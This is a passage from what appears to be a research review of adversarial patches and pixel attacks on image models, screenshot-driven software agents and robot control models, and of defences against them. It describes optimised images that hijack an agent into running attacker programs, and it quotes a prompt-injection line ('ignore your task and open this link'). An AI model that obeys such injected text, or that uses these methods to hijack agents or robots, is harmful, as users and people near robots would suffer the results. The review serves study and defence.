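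Most patches may fail when the attacker cannot control how the camera sees them or how the system uses successive frames. The evidence supports this for patches meant to hide a sign from a passing car. Such a patch has to work against unknown software and keep working as the car approaches, and a single clear detection may be enough to defeat it. Even if the patch worked in 90% of frames, as in Hoory and colleagues' best result, the system would still have several chances to detect the sign every second.

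The sceptical case is weaker when the attacker knows the detector, when a fixed camera always sees the patch from a similar position, or when one false detection is enough to trigger a reaction. Fake signs may therefore be a greater danger to cars than real signs hidden from the detector. Wang's team tested only hiding attacks on the four commercial models, so it is unknown how often a fake sign would fool them.

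## Do patches work on multimodal models, software agents and robots?

Patches can hijack software agents and make robots fail, but mainly when the attacker has the weights of the attacked model or a closely related one. In one experiment, an altered image on the screen made an agent run the attacker's program for every new screen and request, as long as the agent used its most predictable setting. In simulation, patches cut a robot model's task success from 76.5% to almost zero. Patches had much less effect on a robot model with a different design. In one comparison, an ordinary picture of a robot gripper did more harm than an optimised patch.

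### From pixels to sentences and movements

A vision-language model takes an image and text and answers in text. In a common design, an encoder turns the image into tokens, as a vision transformer does. A smaller network, the projector, converts these tokens into the format a language model uses for words. The language model processes the image and text as one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time. The image tokens can influence every word of the answer, so an attacker with the weights can use gradients to find pixel changes that make a chosen sentence more likely.

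A vision-language-action model produces movements instead. OpenVLA, an openly available model used in most of the robot studies below, receives a camera frame and an instruction such as "pick up the can". It returns seven values: three for shifting the robot's hand, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing the gripper. For each shift and turn, it divides the possible range into 256 bins and picks one, much as a classifier picks a label. After the robot moves, the model receives a new frame and picks again.

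| System | Output | The attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A label | A wrong label |
| Vision-language model | Text | A wrong sentence, or a chosen one |
| Software agent | Clicks, keystrokes and commands | A harmful action |
| Robot model | Movements | A failed task, or a chosen movement |

Forcing a model to output a chosen sentence is harder than forcing it to output a chosen label, because every token has to be right. If a model gives each of 33 tokens a probability of 99%, it writes the complete text only 72% of the time. Making a robot fail is easier because many different errors can cause failure, although the robot can sometimes recover when the next frame arrives.

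### Images that hijack screenshot agents

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that use screenshots to operate a Windows computer. A program called a screen parser first marks the buttons, text and pictures in the screenshot. A vision-language model, usually the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, then receives the marked screenshot and the user's request, and writes commands that the computer carries out.

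The attacker controlled one image, either in the desktop wallpaper or in a social media post, which filled about a seventh of the screen. The attack could change each colour value only slightly, so despite the name "malicious image patches", it was a dense attack confined to one region. The small changes made it hard to see, but it needed a much larger area than most patches used against classifiers.

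The goal was to make the model write one of two short programs, 33 and 52 tokens long. One filled the computer's memory and the other opened a pornographic website. An attempt counted as a success only if the output matched the program exactly. The table shows success rates at two settings of "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities.

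| Image made for | Tested on | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, one screen | The same request and screen | 100% | 100% |
| One request, one screen | New requests, same screen | 57% to 100% | 31% to 66% |
| One request, one screen | Same request, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | The same requests and screens | 100% | 90% to 93% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | New requests and new screens | 100% | 75% to 90% |
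| 12 requests, 12 screens | New requests and screens, different parser | 40% to 98% | 24% to 71% |

An adversarial image made for one screen failed on every other screen. Training on 12 screens made the image work on new ones, though these were still fairly similar to the training screens. In the tests, desktop icons moved but never covered the image, and the attacker's post always came first in the feed.

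Success was lower when the agent encountered the image mid-task. Aichberger's team asked the agent to summarise the latest posts on a website, let it find the site by itself, and then inserted the image into the screenshots. On new screens at temperature 0, the two programs appeared in 67% and 42% of cases. At temperature 1 the rates were 45% and 38%, but these are based on very little data because the agent reached the site in only one of five runs at that setting.

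The researchers optimised one attack image against three Llama 3.2 models together, and it succeeded at least nine times out of ten on agents that used them. It did not transfer to a fourth model, the 90-billion-parameter version without instruction training, even though the three included the instruction-trained version of the same size. Targeted patches also transfer poorly between classifiers.

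Aichberger and colleagues argue that the threat is serious even at a success rate of one in a million, because hundreds of millions of people may come to use such agents. That rate would produce hundreds of victims only if enough users run a model that the attacker had used to make the image. An agent whose developer keeps the weights secret is a much harder target. The experiment used Llama 3.2 models, which Meta released in 2024, so it is also weak evidence about agents built on models from 2026.

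### Readable text is a different attack

An attacker can also write an instruction on the screen in plain words, such as "ignore your task and open this link". This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model can read and tends to follow instructions. The attacker needs no gradients, and the same words may work on many unrelated models. Aichberger and colleagues report that Evtimov's team found human-written instructions could mislead even agents built on state-of-the-art models, and that Zhang's team diverted agents with pop-up windows.

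An optimised image contains no message a person could read. Its effect depends on the weights of particular models, so it can fail on a closely related one. Optimised images and written instructions also call for different defences. A text filter can catch a written instruction but would find nothing in Aichberger's images, because the team chose regions where the screen parser had marked no text or buttons.

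Text in a pop-up reaches an agent through the screenshot, just as the image used by Aichberger and colleagues does. Their claim that text attacks are limited because they depend on access to the agent's text input is therefore too strong. For an attacker who does not know which model an agent uses, readable text currently looks easier to use than an optimised patch. Success with readable text is not evidence that optimised patches work, so a patch that contains words needs a control in which the same words appear in an ordinary font.

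### Large errors matter more than wrong bins

Many wrong outputs hardly change a robot's movement. Moving to the next bin, for example, changes OpenVLA's output by only about 0.007. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces the Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA), which is designed to cause large errors.

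Suppose a movement has only four bins, with the values 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, and the correct value is 0.25. The table shows the probability of each bin and the expected value, which is the average of the four values weighted by their probabilities:

| | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Patch A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
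| Patch B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

A standard untargeted attack treats the two patches as equally good, because both lower the probability of the correct bin to 0.10. UADA minimises

(expected value − value of the bin farthest from the correct one)²

This is 0.24 for patch A and 0.01 for patch B, so UADA prefers patch B, which makes the robot move much too far.

Wang, Han and colleagues tested the patches on LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten tasks, and ran each task 50 times. They made some patches from simulated scenes and others from recordings of real robots, and also tried a patch of random noise. The table shows average task success. Some attacks have a range of results because the researchers aimed them at either one direction of movement or three.

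| Patch | Made from simulated scenes | Made from real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Random noise | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Standard untargeted attack | 0.2% to 0.5% | 21.2% to 26.2% |
| UADA | 0.0% to 0.2% | 0.0% to 3.2% |

When the patch was made from simulated scenes, the standard attack already made almost every task fail, so UADA could hardly improve on it. UADA outperformed the standard attack when the patch was made from different data. The paper labels the right-hand column "physical", but all of these runs took place in the simulator. The attacked models were also versions of OpenVLA, the model used to make the patches.

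The team also tried to hold a single movement at zero. With patches made from simulated scenes, tasks failed in 68% to almost 100% of runs, depending on the movement. The failure rate was lowest when the patch targeted a rotation that the tasks rarely needed. A robot can fail without making the movement the attacker chose, so these figures show disruption rather than control. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) pursues control more directly, with natural-looking patches designed to trigger a chosen action whenever they are in the camera's view. The attacker has access either to the model's gradients or only to its predicted actions.

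Most of these attacks assume that the attacker has recordings of complete runs. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, the attacker sees only the start of a run, makes one patch from it and leaves that patch in place for the rest. The team reports that the patch significantly lowered task success in simulation and on real robots.

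### Patches for robot models the attacker has not seen

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, tried to make one patch that works on models the attacker cannot access. Their method, UPA-RFAS, pushes the image features as far as possible from their normal values rather than targeting particular movements, on the theory that related models represent images in similar ways. It also draws the model's attention to the patch and moves the patch's features away from the meaning of the instruction and towards phrases such as "pick up" or "left".

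They made the patches on OpenVLA and tested them on three other models, with 100 simulated runs for each of LIBERO's four task groups. OpenVLA-oft and OpenVLA-oft-w are retrained versions of OpenVLA, while π0 has a different architecture and training data. The table shows average task success:

| Attacked model | Patches made from | No patch | Best earlier attack | UPA-RFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
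| OpenVLA-oft-w | Simulated scenes | 98.3% | 41.3% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-oft-w | Real recordings | 98.3% | 65.0% | 40.3% |
| OpenVLA-oft | Simulated scenes | 97.0% | 60.8% | 43.5% |
| OpenVLA-oft | Real recordings | 97.0% | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | Simulated scenes | 92.0% | 88.5% | 86.0% |
| π0 | Real recordings | 92.0% | 89.0% | 83.5% |

The patches transferred well within the OpenVLA family but barely to π0. Success on π0 fell by 6 to 8.5 percentage points, not much more than the 4.8-point fall that random noise caused on OpenVLA. Without a result for a random patch on π0, it is unclear how much of the fall came from optimising the patches. With simulated scenes, the advantage over the best earlier attack was ten runs out of 400, which could be chance. Lu and colleagues' claim that the attack consistently transfers across models is therefore too strong.

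Most of the attack's strength came from displacing the image features. Removing that objective raised OpenVLA-oft's task success rate from 61.5% to 85.8% with patches made from real recordings. Removing the attention or language objective raised it only to 62.5% or 63.5%, respectively. Patch size had a much larger effect, with task success falling from 79.8% when the patch covered 3% of the image to 20.8% when it covered 10%. The researchers placed the patches where they did not hide the objects the robot needed.

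### A picture of a gripper as a control

A random-noise patch is a weak control for these experiments because it can show that an attack needs more than a colourful square, but not that it needs optimisation. Wang, Han and colleagues noticed that some of their patches looked strikingly like the joints of a robot arm. If a robot model mistakes such a patch for the robot's arm, an ordinary picture of a robot might work too.

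*Detect and Suppress* tested this on π0.5, a successor to π0, using LIBERO's group of long tasks. It compared a UADA patch made for that model with an unoptimised picture of a gripper. Each patch appeared for only ten frames at a time, either three or ten times per run. Without any patch, the robot succeeded in 54.4% of 500 runs.

| Patch | Three intervals | Ten intervals |
|---|---|---|
| UADA | 46.8% | 26.0% |
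| Gripper picture | 30.4% | 4.4% |

The gripper picture did more harm in both settings. Even with a UADA patch visible for the whole run, the robot succeeded 12.4% of the time, more often than when the gripper picture appeared in ten intervals. A large fall in task success therefore does not by itself show that a patch exploits a weakness only optimisation could find. An attack paper should also test a meaningful but unoptimised picture of the same size in the same position.

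The comparison does not prove that optimisation is useless. The paper does not give the size of the gripper picture, and a larger or better-placed picture would have an advantage. UADA may also be a poor fit for π0.5, because it relies on OpenVLA's bins. Wang, Li and Xu (2026) left UADA out of their tests on π0 in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* because π0 produces continuous movements rather than binned ones.

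Wang, Li and Xu offer a second comparison. They inserted a natural-looking extra robot arm, which they call a "phantom robot", into the camera image. They then tested several optimised patches on the same tasks, including *VLA-Hijack* and EDPA. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) tries to make the model overlook the real arm and attend to the patch instead. EDPA, from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), disrupts the image features and their link to the instruction. The table shows task success averaged over the four task groups:

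| Attack | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 92.0% |
| Extra robot arm, not optimised | 4.0% | 45.3% |
| UADA | 0.0% | – |
| UPA-RFAS | 0.0% | 76.3% |
| EDPA | 0.3% | 81.5% |
| VLA-Hijack | 2.0% | 21.3% |

On OpenVLA, every attack in the table made nearly all tasks fail. On π0, the extra arm did more harm than two of the three optimised patches, but less than the third, VLA-Hijack. An optimised patch can therefore do more harm than a natural picture, but many published patches do not.

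The model's internal features help explain why pictures of robots work as patches. Wang, Li and Xu found that a UADA patch produced features at its position that resembled those of the robot, and UPA-RFAS had a similar effect. Lu and colleagues had argued that their patch avoids imitating objects. Both can be right, because a patch can produce robot-like features in the model without looking like a robot to a person. When Wang, Li and Xu forced UADA to leave the features of the real arm nearly unchanged, it became about as weak as a random-noise patch.

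### How much does suppressing the patch's feature recover?

The defence in *Detect and Suppress* has two parts. A detector looks for signs of a patch in the model's internal values. When it finds them, the defence subtracts some of the internal feature that responds most consistently to the patch. The table shows task success on π0.5, including a version that always subtracts the feature and one that knows exactly when the patch is visible:

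| Defence | UADA, 3 intervals | UADA, 10 intervals | Gripper, 3 intervals | Gripper, 10 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 26.0% | 30.4% | 4.4% |
| On when the detector responds | 49.2% | 32.4% | 46.4% | 33.6% |
| On when the patch is visible | 52.2% | 29.2% | 50.0% | 31.8% |
| Always on | 9.4% | 16.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The defence recovered about 60% to 70% of the success lost to the gripper picture and about a quarter to a third of that lost to UADA. The gain against UADA with three intervals was only 12 of 500 runs, which could be chance. The researchers also adjusted the strength of the subtraction for each of the two interval counts, which a robot's operator could not do without knowing how often the patch would appear.

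The defence worked less well on SmolVLA, a smaller robot model. It raised success under UADA by at most 1.4 percentage points and lowered success without a patch from 41.4% to 36.6%. It also failed on both models when the UADA patch was always visible, as a sticker in front of a fixed camera would be. In that test, success on π0.5 fell from 12.4% to 9.0%.

The detector does not respond only to attacks. The version trained on UADA patches also responded to every frame with random noise, but to only 6% of frames with a white patch. The researchers trained a separate detector for the gripper picture, so the better results in that column do not show that one defence handles both patches.

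### What happened on real robots

Three of the teams give details of hardware tests. Wang, Han and colleagues ran 100 trials in which an industrial arm with a fixed webcam grasped, placed and handled objects. With a UADA patch, the arm failed in just over 43% of the trials, compared with nearly 100% in simulation. Their main results don't include a failure rate for a plain patch on the same tasks, so some of these failures may have had other causes.

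Lu and colleagues had a robot attempt three tasks three times each with their patch in view, and it failed every time. They present this as a demonstration rather than a measurement.

Wang, Li and Xu provide the clearest comparison. Their robot, controlled by OpenVLA, had to put a yellow toy duck into a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one. The patch came from an attack by Wang, Han and colleagues that pushes the robot's hand in the wrong direction. A defence that compares the arm's position from its joint sensors with its apparent position in the image raised the number of successes to 16 of 20. The drop from 19 to 5 is too large to be chance, but the experiment tested only one task on one robot and didn't include a random patch or a picture of a gripper as a control.

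Patches disrupted robots in these tests more often than stickers hid signs from commercial cars, perhaps because the robots' cameras had a steady view of the patch and OpenVLA's weights are public.

None of these experiments on agents and robots altered just one pixel or a few scattered ones. Software agents would be a more natural target for such an attack than robots, because the attacker's image reaches them without passing through a camera. But many agents shrink the screenshot before the model receives it, which would weaken the effect of a single altered pixel.

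## Which defences survive an attacker who knows them?

Two kinds of defence have kept much of their effectiveness against attackers who know them. A CIFAR-10 network trained on scattered-pixel attacks still classified 58% of images correctly when an attacker could change 20 pixels, while a normally trained network classified almost none correctly. A person detector that combines a filter for suspicious regions with training on attacked images kept an average precision of 88% under a patch attack designed against it. Several other defences have good results only against patches made for undefended models, which is weak evidence that they would stop an attacker who plans around them.

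Researchers defend vision models mainly with adversarial training or with programs that look for the altered region before classification and blur, mask or repaint it.

Adversarial training and patch filters both need to be tested against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Adversarial training uses only the images that one attack finds, so a different attack may find others that fool the network. A patch filter detects a telltale feature such as strong contrast, and an attacker who knows the feature can try to make a patch without it.

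A white-box attacker can trace the gradient back through both the network and the filter to the colours of the patch. If the filter makes a yes-or-no decision, which has no useful gradient, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged. A black-box attacker needs no extra step, because every query already passes through the filter.

### Two early defences

*Local Gradients Smoothing* measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, which are usually larger in a patch than in a natural photograph, and weakens the blocks with the largest differences before classification. Digital watermarking, a defence that Hayes introduced in 2018, uses ideas from software that removes watermarks from pictures. It looks for a dense cluster of pixels that strongly influence the label and fills the area with colours from its surroundings.

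Both defences looked effective against patches made for an undefended network. In 2020, Chiang and colleagues broke them by taking the defences into account when making the patches.

More recent figures show a similar contrast for smoothing. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) reports that smoothing raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under Brown and colleagues' patch attack from about 3% to 53.9%. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, tested smoothing against an attacker who knew about it, using a person detector that already had adversarial training. Smoothing raised the detector's average precision under attack only from 55.5% to 63.3% with a patch on the body, and from 9.6% to 35.4% with a larger patch on a T-shirt.

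### Training on patches

Adversarial training looks for the network weights that minimise

average over images of [max over allowed changes δ of error(x + δ)]

The maximum stands for the strongest possible attack on each image. Finding it exactly is impractical, so training uses a quick attack instead.

Rao and colleagues trained networks on patches that moved during the attack. They reported that this made networks for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs much more robust without lowering their ordinary accuracy. Zhong and Liu later trained networks on patches made by their own attack, Sparse-PGD, and tested them with several others, including Rao and colleagues'. The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could place one 5×5 patch:

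| Training | No attack | Rao and colleagues' attack | Random search | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.9% | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| On scattered pixels | 89.8% | 35.0% | 56.4% | 26.7% |
| On 5×5 patches | 89.5% | 73.1% | 72.9% | 55.9% |

Training on patches raised robust accuracy from 1.7% to 55.9% and lowered ordinary accuracy by about four percentage points. Testing with only Rao and colleagues' attack would have overstated robust accuracy by 17 points, so other evaluations that used only that attack may also overstate robustness.

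Training on scattered pixels gave only about half as much robust accuracy against the patch, even though the patch is one possible arrangement of 25 pixels. The network evidently learns to resist the kinds of change used in training, and an attacker can choose a different kind.

Patch training was less effective on ImageNet-100. It raised robust accuracy against two 10×10 patches from 4.0% to 35.8%, compared with 81.6% accuracy without an attack. Accuracy was 64.0% against random search alone, so the choice of attack again made a large difference.

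### Training on scattered pixels

To defend against scattered-pixel attacks, Zhong and Liu trained two networks on images altered by Sparse-PGD, running the attack for 20 steps on each batch. One network used standard adversarial training, and the other used TRADES, a variant that also penalises the network for giving different answers on the original and altered images. The attack could change 120 pixels during training, rather than the 20 used for testing, because training against a stronger attack improved the results.

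The table compares them with networks trained on the older attack PGD0. Each column shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that could change 20 pixels. The Sparse-PGD column shows the result for the stronger of its two versions.

| Training | No attack | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS (random search) | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
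| PGD0, standard | 77.5% | 56.0% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| PGD0, TRADES | 90.0% | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Sparse-PGD, standard | 84.5% | 78.0% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Sparse-PGD, TRADES | 89.8% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

All four adversarially trained networks did well against the attack they had trained on and much worse against random search. The networks trained on PGD0 lost nearly all their accuracy. Accuracy fell from about 75% to 36% for the standard Sparse-PGD network, and from about 82% to 62% for the TRADES network.

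GRS, the gradient-guided random search, reduced the share of images that withstood attack a little further. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which used a smaller set of test images, 34.8% withstood GRS on the standard network and 58.0% on the TRADES network, compared with 35.2% and 61.3% for sparse-AutoAttack. Only the difference on the TRADES network is too large to be chance. Some images withstood one attack but not the other, and just 56.3% withstood both on the TRADES network.

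Even these numbers are too high, since two small patches had already reduced the accuracy of what appears to be the same TRADES network to 46.7%. That is still far above the 17% or less for networks trained against other kinds of attack. Training on sparse attacks therefore provides real protection, but a better search removes a good part of the apparent robustness.

### How a misleading gradient hides weak spots

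Adversarial training lowers the error on the images that the training attack finds. This can happen because the network has become harder to fool, or because its gradient now leads the attack in the wrong direction, an effect called gradient masking.

Suppose an image has a margin of 0.10, and one of its pixels has a red value of 0.2. The margin's slope at that point is −0.5, so raising the red value looks promising:

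| Red value | Margin predicted from the slope | True margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | 0.25 |

An attack that follows the gradient raises the red value to 1.0, which makes the network more confident in the right answer. Sparse-PGD accepts such steps. A random search may also try 1.0, but it undoes the change when the margin rises. If it later tries 0.0, the attack succeeds.

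Measurements on the two Sparse-PGD networks are consistent with this. In the GRS experiments, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of changing one more pixel was −0.29 for the standard network and −0.13 for the TRADES network, compared with 0.10 to 0.28 for nine networks trained against dense attacks. The gradient was also no better than chance at picking a pixel's colour on the two Sparse-PGD networks, where changes that followed it lowered the margin only 0.6 to 0.9 times as often as random ones. On the other nine networks, changes that followed the gradient lowered the margin at least twice as often as random ones.

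A change to the attack provides stronger evidence. When GRS accepted every step instead of only those that improved the attack, the TRADES network's accuracy under attack rose from 58.0% to 87.2%. The network had the same weak spots in both tests, but the version that accepted every step missed most of them.

GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 percentage points on the TRADES network, even though every measurement suggested that the gradient was useless there. GRS's developers list this result as an open question.

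Training on sparse attacks doesn't always produce a misleading gradient. Zhong and Liu trained a network on German traffic signs and let the attacker change 600 pixels, about 1.2% of the image. Accuracy was 88.6% under Sparse-PGD and 88.4% under random search, so the two attacks were about equally strong. The combined attack reduced accuracy to 85.4%, compared with 0.3% for a normally trained network, and accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 99.8%. The patch-trained CIFAR-10 network showed no such problem either, since Sparse-PGD was stronger against it than random search.

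### Blurring regions with unusual contrast

Zhang and colleagues' defence, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), looks for strong contrast at several scales. It converts the image to grey and divides it into blocks of 2×2 pixels. For a block with the values a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it calculates three differences:

- left against right: (a − b + c − d)/2
- top against bottom: (a + b − c − d)/2
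- one diagonal against the other: (a − b − c + d)/2

It then combines them into one number by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. A smooth block with rows (0.50, 0.52) and (0.51, 0.53) gives 0.02, while a patch-like block with rows (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8) gives 0.71. ASD averages each result with those of neighbouring blocks and marks the region as suspicious if the average is above 0.17.

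To find coarser patterns, ASD shrinks the image by half and repeats the calculation, up to three times in all. It then blurs the marked regions and passes the image to the detector. At a coarse scale, ASD can mistake a small person's outline for part of a patch, so it runs the detector four times per image, once on the original and once on the blurred version from each number of scales, and merges the results.

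An attacker could avoid the filter by making a low-contrast patch. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined ASD with a detector that had adversarial training against dense attacks of up to 8/255. They tested the result with three adaptive attacks, all with full access to the filter and the detector. The table shows the average precision for people:

| Adaptive attack | ASD with a normal detector | ASD with an adversarially trained detector |
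|---|---|---|
| Gradient traced through filter and detector | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| Extra penalty for contrast | 71.9% | 88.0% |
| Grey levels limited to a narrow range | 58.8% | 92.7% |

The low-contrast patch worked best against the normal detector and worst against the adversarially trained one, which supports combining the two defences. Zhang and colleagues' mathematical argument for the combination is weaker. They prove that a small change to every pixel produces only small contrast values, but wrongly conclude that small contrast values must come from small changes. A plain grey square has no internal contrast, but placing it over a black coat greatly changes every pixel it covers.

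They also compared ASD with other defences by adding each to the same adversarially trained detector and attacking it adaptively. SAC and NAPGuard, two earlier defences, use trained networks to locate patches.

| Defence added | No attack | Patch on the body | Patch on a T-shirt | Pattern covering the clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% |
| SAC | 96.0% | 55.5% | 9.0% | 26.1% |
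| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 82.1% | 36.8% | 27.6% |
| ASD | 96.1% | 88.0% | 62.0% | 70.1% |

SAC gave no added protection once the attacker knew about it. ASD did best under all three attacks and did not lower precision on these unattacked images, but on the larger COCO collection it lowered the detector's mean average precision from 37.4% to 34.9%.

These results are the best evidence here for detection and removal, but they may be too favourable. Zhang and colleagues designed the attacks on their own defence, and all three rely on gradients. ASD's decision to blur a region is a yes-or-no step, so no useful gradient passes through it. The contrast penalty partly makes up for this, but they used it at only one strength. A random-search attack on the complete system would be a useful additional test, because random search exposed weaknesses in the Sparse-PGD networks that gradient attacks had missed.

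### Defences tested only with existing patches

PatchBlock, by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, is a defensive filter for small devices such as cameras and robots. It cuts the image into overlapping windows and measures how much information the pixel values in each window share with those in neighbouring windows. This measurement is unusually high for patches. An "isolation forest" then looks for outliers by repeatedly splitting the windows into groups according to their measurements. A window that ends up alone after a few splits is probably an outlier. PatchBlock simplifies the most unusual windows, keeping about 85% to 90% of their information, and puts them back into the image.

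The filter raised ImageNet accuracy under Brown and colleagues' attack from 3.0% to 68.7% with ResNet-50 and from 0% to 77.9% with a vision transformer. Without a patch or the filter, the two networks were 79.5% and 83.9% accurate. The filter took 0.07 seconds per image on a laptop and about 0.32 seconds on the smallest device, roughly three to six times as long as the networks themselves.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues state that their attacker knows the defence, but they tested PatchBlock with existing attacks (those of Brown and colleagues, *LaVAN*, and a patch for person detectors) and report none designed to get past it. An obvious attack of that kind would penalise the measurement that the filter relies on, as Zhang and colleagues did with contrast. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also describe the loss of accuracy on unaltered images as minimal, but do not give the accuracy with the filter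 on. That figure matters because the filter picks out the most unusual windows in every image, whether or not there is a patch.

The person-detection results may come from very few examples. On one dataset, the scores were 14.28% without the filter and 92.86% with it, which match 2 and 13 out of 14.

*The Unseen Adversaries* takes a simpler approach and only detects whether an image contains a patch. It extracts features with a standard vision network and passes them to a traditional classifier. With VGG16 features and an AdaBoost classifier, accuracy on COCO photographs was 99% to 100% when the same patch appeared in training and testing. Half of the test images had a patch, so guessing would have given 50%. All ten patches came from a collection that Pintor and colleagues made to fool image classifiers, not this detector. The high accuracy therefore shows that the detector can recognise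 known patches, but an attacker could optimise a new patch to fool both the image classifier and the detector.

### A median filter against one changed pixel

A much simpler filter removes most isolated pixels. A 3×3 median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine pixels in the square around it. In a colour image, it does this separately for red, green and blue. Suppose an attacker raises the centre of this smooth area from 0.51 to 1.00:

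| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 0.49 | **1.00** | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The nine values, sorted, are 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51, 0.51, 0.52 and 1.00. The filter sets the centre to the fifth value, 0.50, which is the same result it would have given without the attack. Averaging the nine values would give 0.56, so part of the attacker's change would remain.

An attacker who knows about the filter can look for a more sensitive place, such as the corner of a dark object on a bright background:

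| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose a 3×3 median filter covers four dark pixels with value 0.1 and five bright ones with value 0.9, so the median is 0.9. If the attacker turns one bright pixel black, the median falls to 0.1. One changed pixel can therefore still make a large difference to the filtered image, and it may affect several output pixels because it lies in nine overlapping squares. But a single change can only move the median to the next value in sorted order, which usually has little effect in smooth areas and along straight edges. This leaves the attacker with far fewer useful pixels to choose from than in an unfiltered image.

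The filter also distorts clean images. In the corner, it changes the centre from its original value of 0.1 to 0.9. It erases lines one pixel wide, because they fill only three of the nine pixels in the filter's window. This matters little in a large photograph but can remove important detail from a 32×32 image. Training the network on filtered images might recover some of the lost accuracy.

A 3×3 median filter is a plausible defence against one-pixel attacks but not against patches. An attacker who controls five of the nine values in a window can set the median to almost anything, and a 20×20 patch passes through the filter nearly unchanged except at its corners and in its finest detail.

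An adaptive test of a filtering defence would be easy to run. Su and colleagues' one-pixel search needs only the model's output probabilities, so an attacker could run it on the filter and network together, scoring each candidate after filtering. Filtering images made to attack the unprotected network would show only that those particular pixel changes no longer work.

### Looking for attacks in a batch of images

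*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares recent inputs, as a group, with a reference set of clean images and raises an alarm if the two groups differ too much. It measures how widely the features computed just before the classifier's final layer are spread across the group, and how those features vary when random noise is added to each image.

For the spread, suppose two clean images have an average similarity of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two recent inputs have an average similarity of 0.3. The spreads are 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the squared difference is 0.09. To decide whether this is unusual, USAD pools the two groups, splits the pool at random many times and recalculates the difference each time. It raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones. This limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches if the clean inputs come from the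 same distribution as the reference set. The full method combines the spread with the noise measurement before this comparison.

Zhou and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method and tried to fool the classifier while keeping the measurements normal. The table shows how often USAD detected batches made up entirely of attacked CIFAR-10 images, with dense changes of up to 4/255:

| Images in the batch | Standard attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack on the spread measure alone |
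|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 81.8% | 18.6% |
| 20 | 100% | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.4% |

The spread measure alone detected every batch under the standard attack but failed badly under the adaptive one. Combining the two measures made the test much harder to evade. Zhou and colleagues also tested attacks that limit the number of changes, but the adaptive attack in their main results was dense, so its success or failure is weak evidence about an attacker who changes a few pixels or adds a patch.

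USAD is less likely to detect an attack when fewer images in the batch are attacked. In batches of 50 images under the standard attack, it raised an alarm 90.0% of the time when 20 were attacked, but only 35.0% when 10 were. An attacker who needs just one wrong answer could hide one altered image among many normal ones. The alarm does not identify the altered image or correct the label, so the operator needs another defence or a person to check the batch.

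The test is harder to use on a camera feed. At 30 frames per second and ten frames per batch, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce a false alarm about every seven seconds. Successive frames also resemble one another much more than a random set of reference photographs do, and Zhou and colleagues warn that harmless differences of this kind can trigger an alarm. The method seems better suited to an online service that receives separate images from many users. It might also help catch black-box attackers, who search by sending hundreds of altered versions of the same picture.

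## What can be proved about robustness to patches and changed pixels?

For many images, researchers can prove that no patch up to a given size will change a classifier's answer. The defence PatchCleanser provides such a proof for 62.1% of ImageNet photographs when the patch covers up to 2% of the picture, and it barely lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Proofs for scattered pixels cover fewer pixels, typically between 3 and 16, depending on the method and the images.

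Researchers call such a proof a certificate. It covers every attack within the threat model, including those nobody has invented yet. Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that a model classifies correctly and for which the certificate holds. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy, whereas tests with actual attacks give an upper limit.

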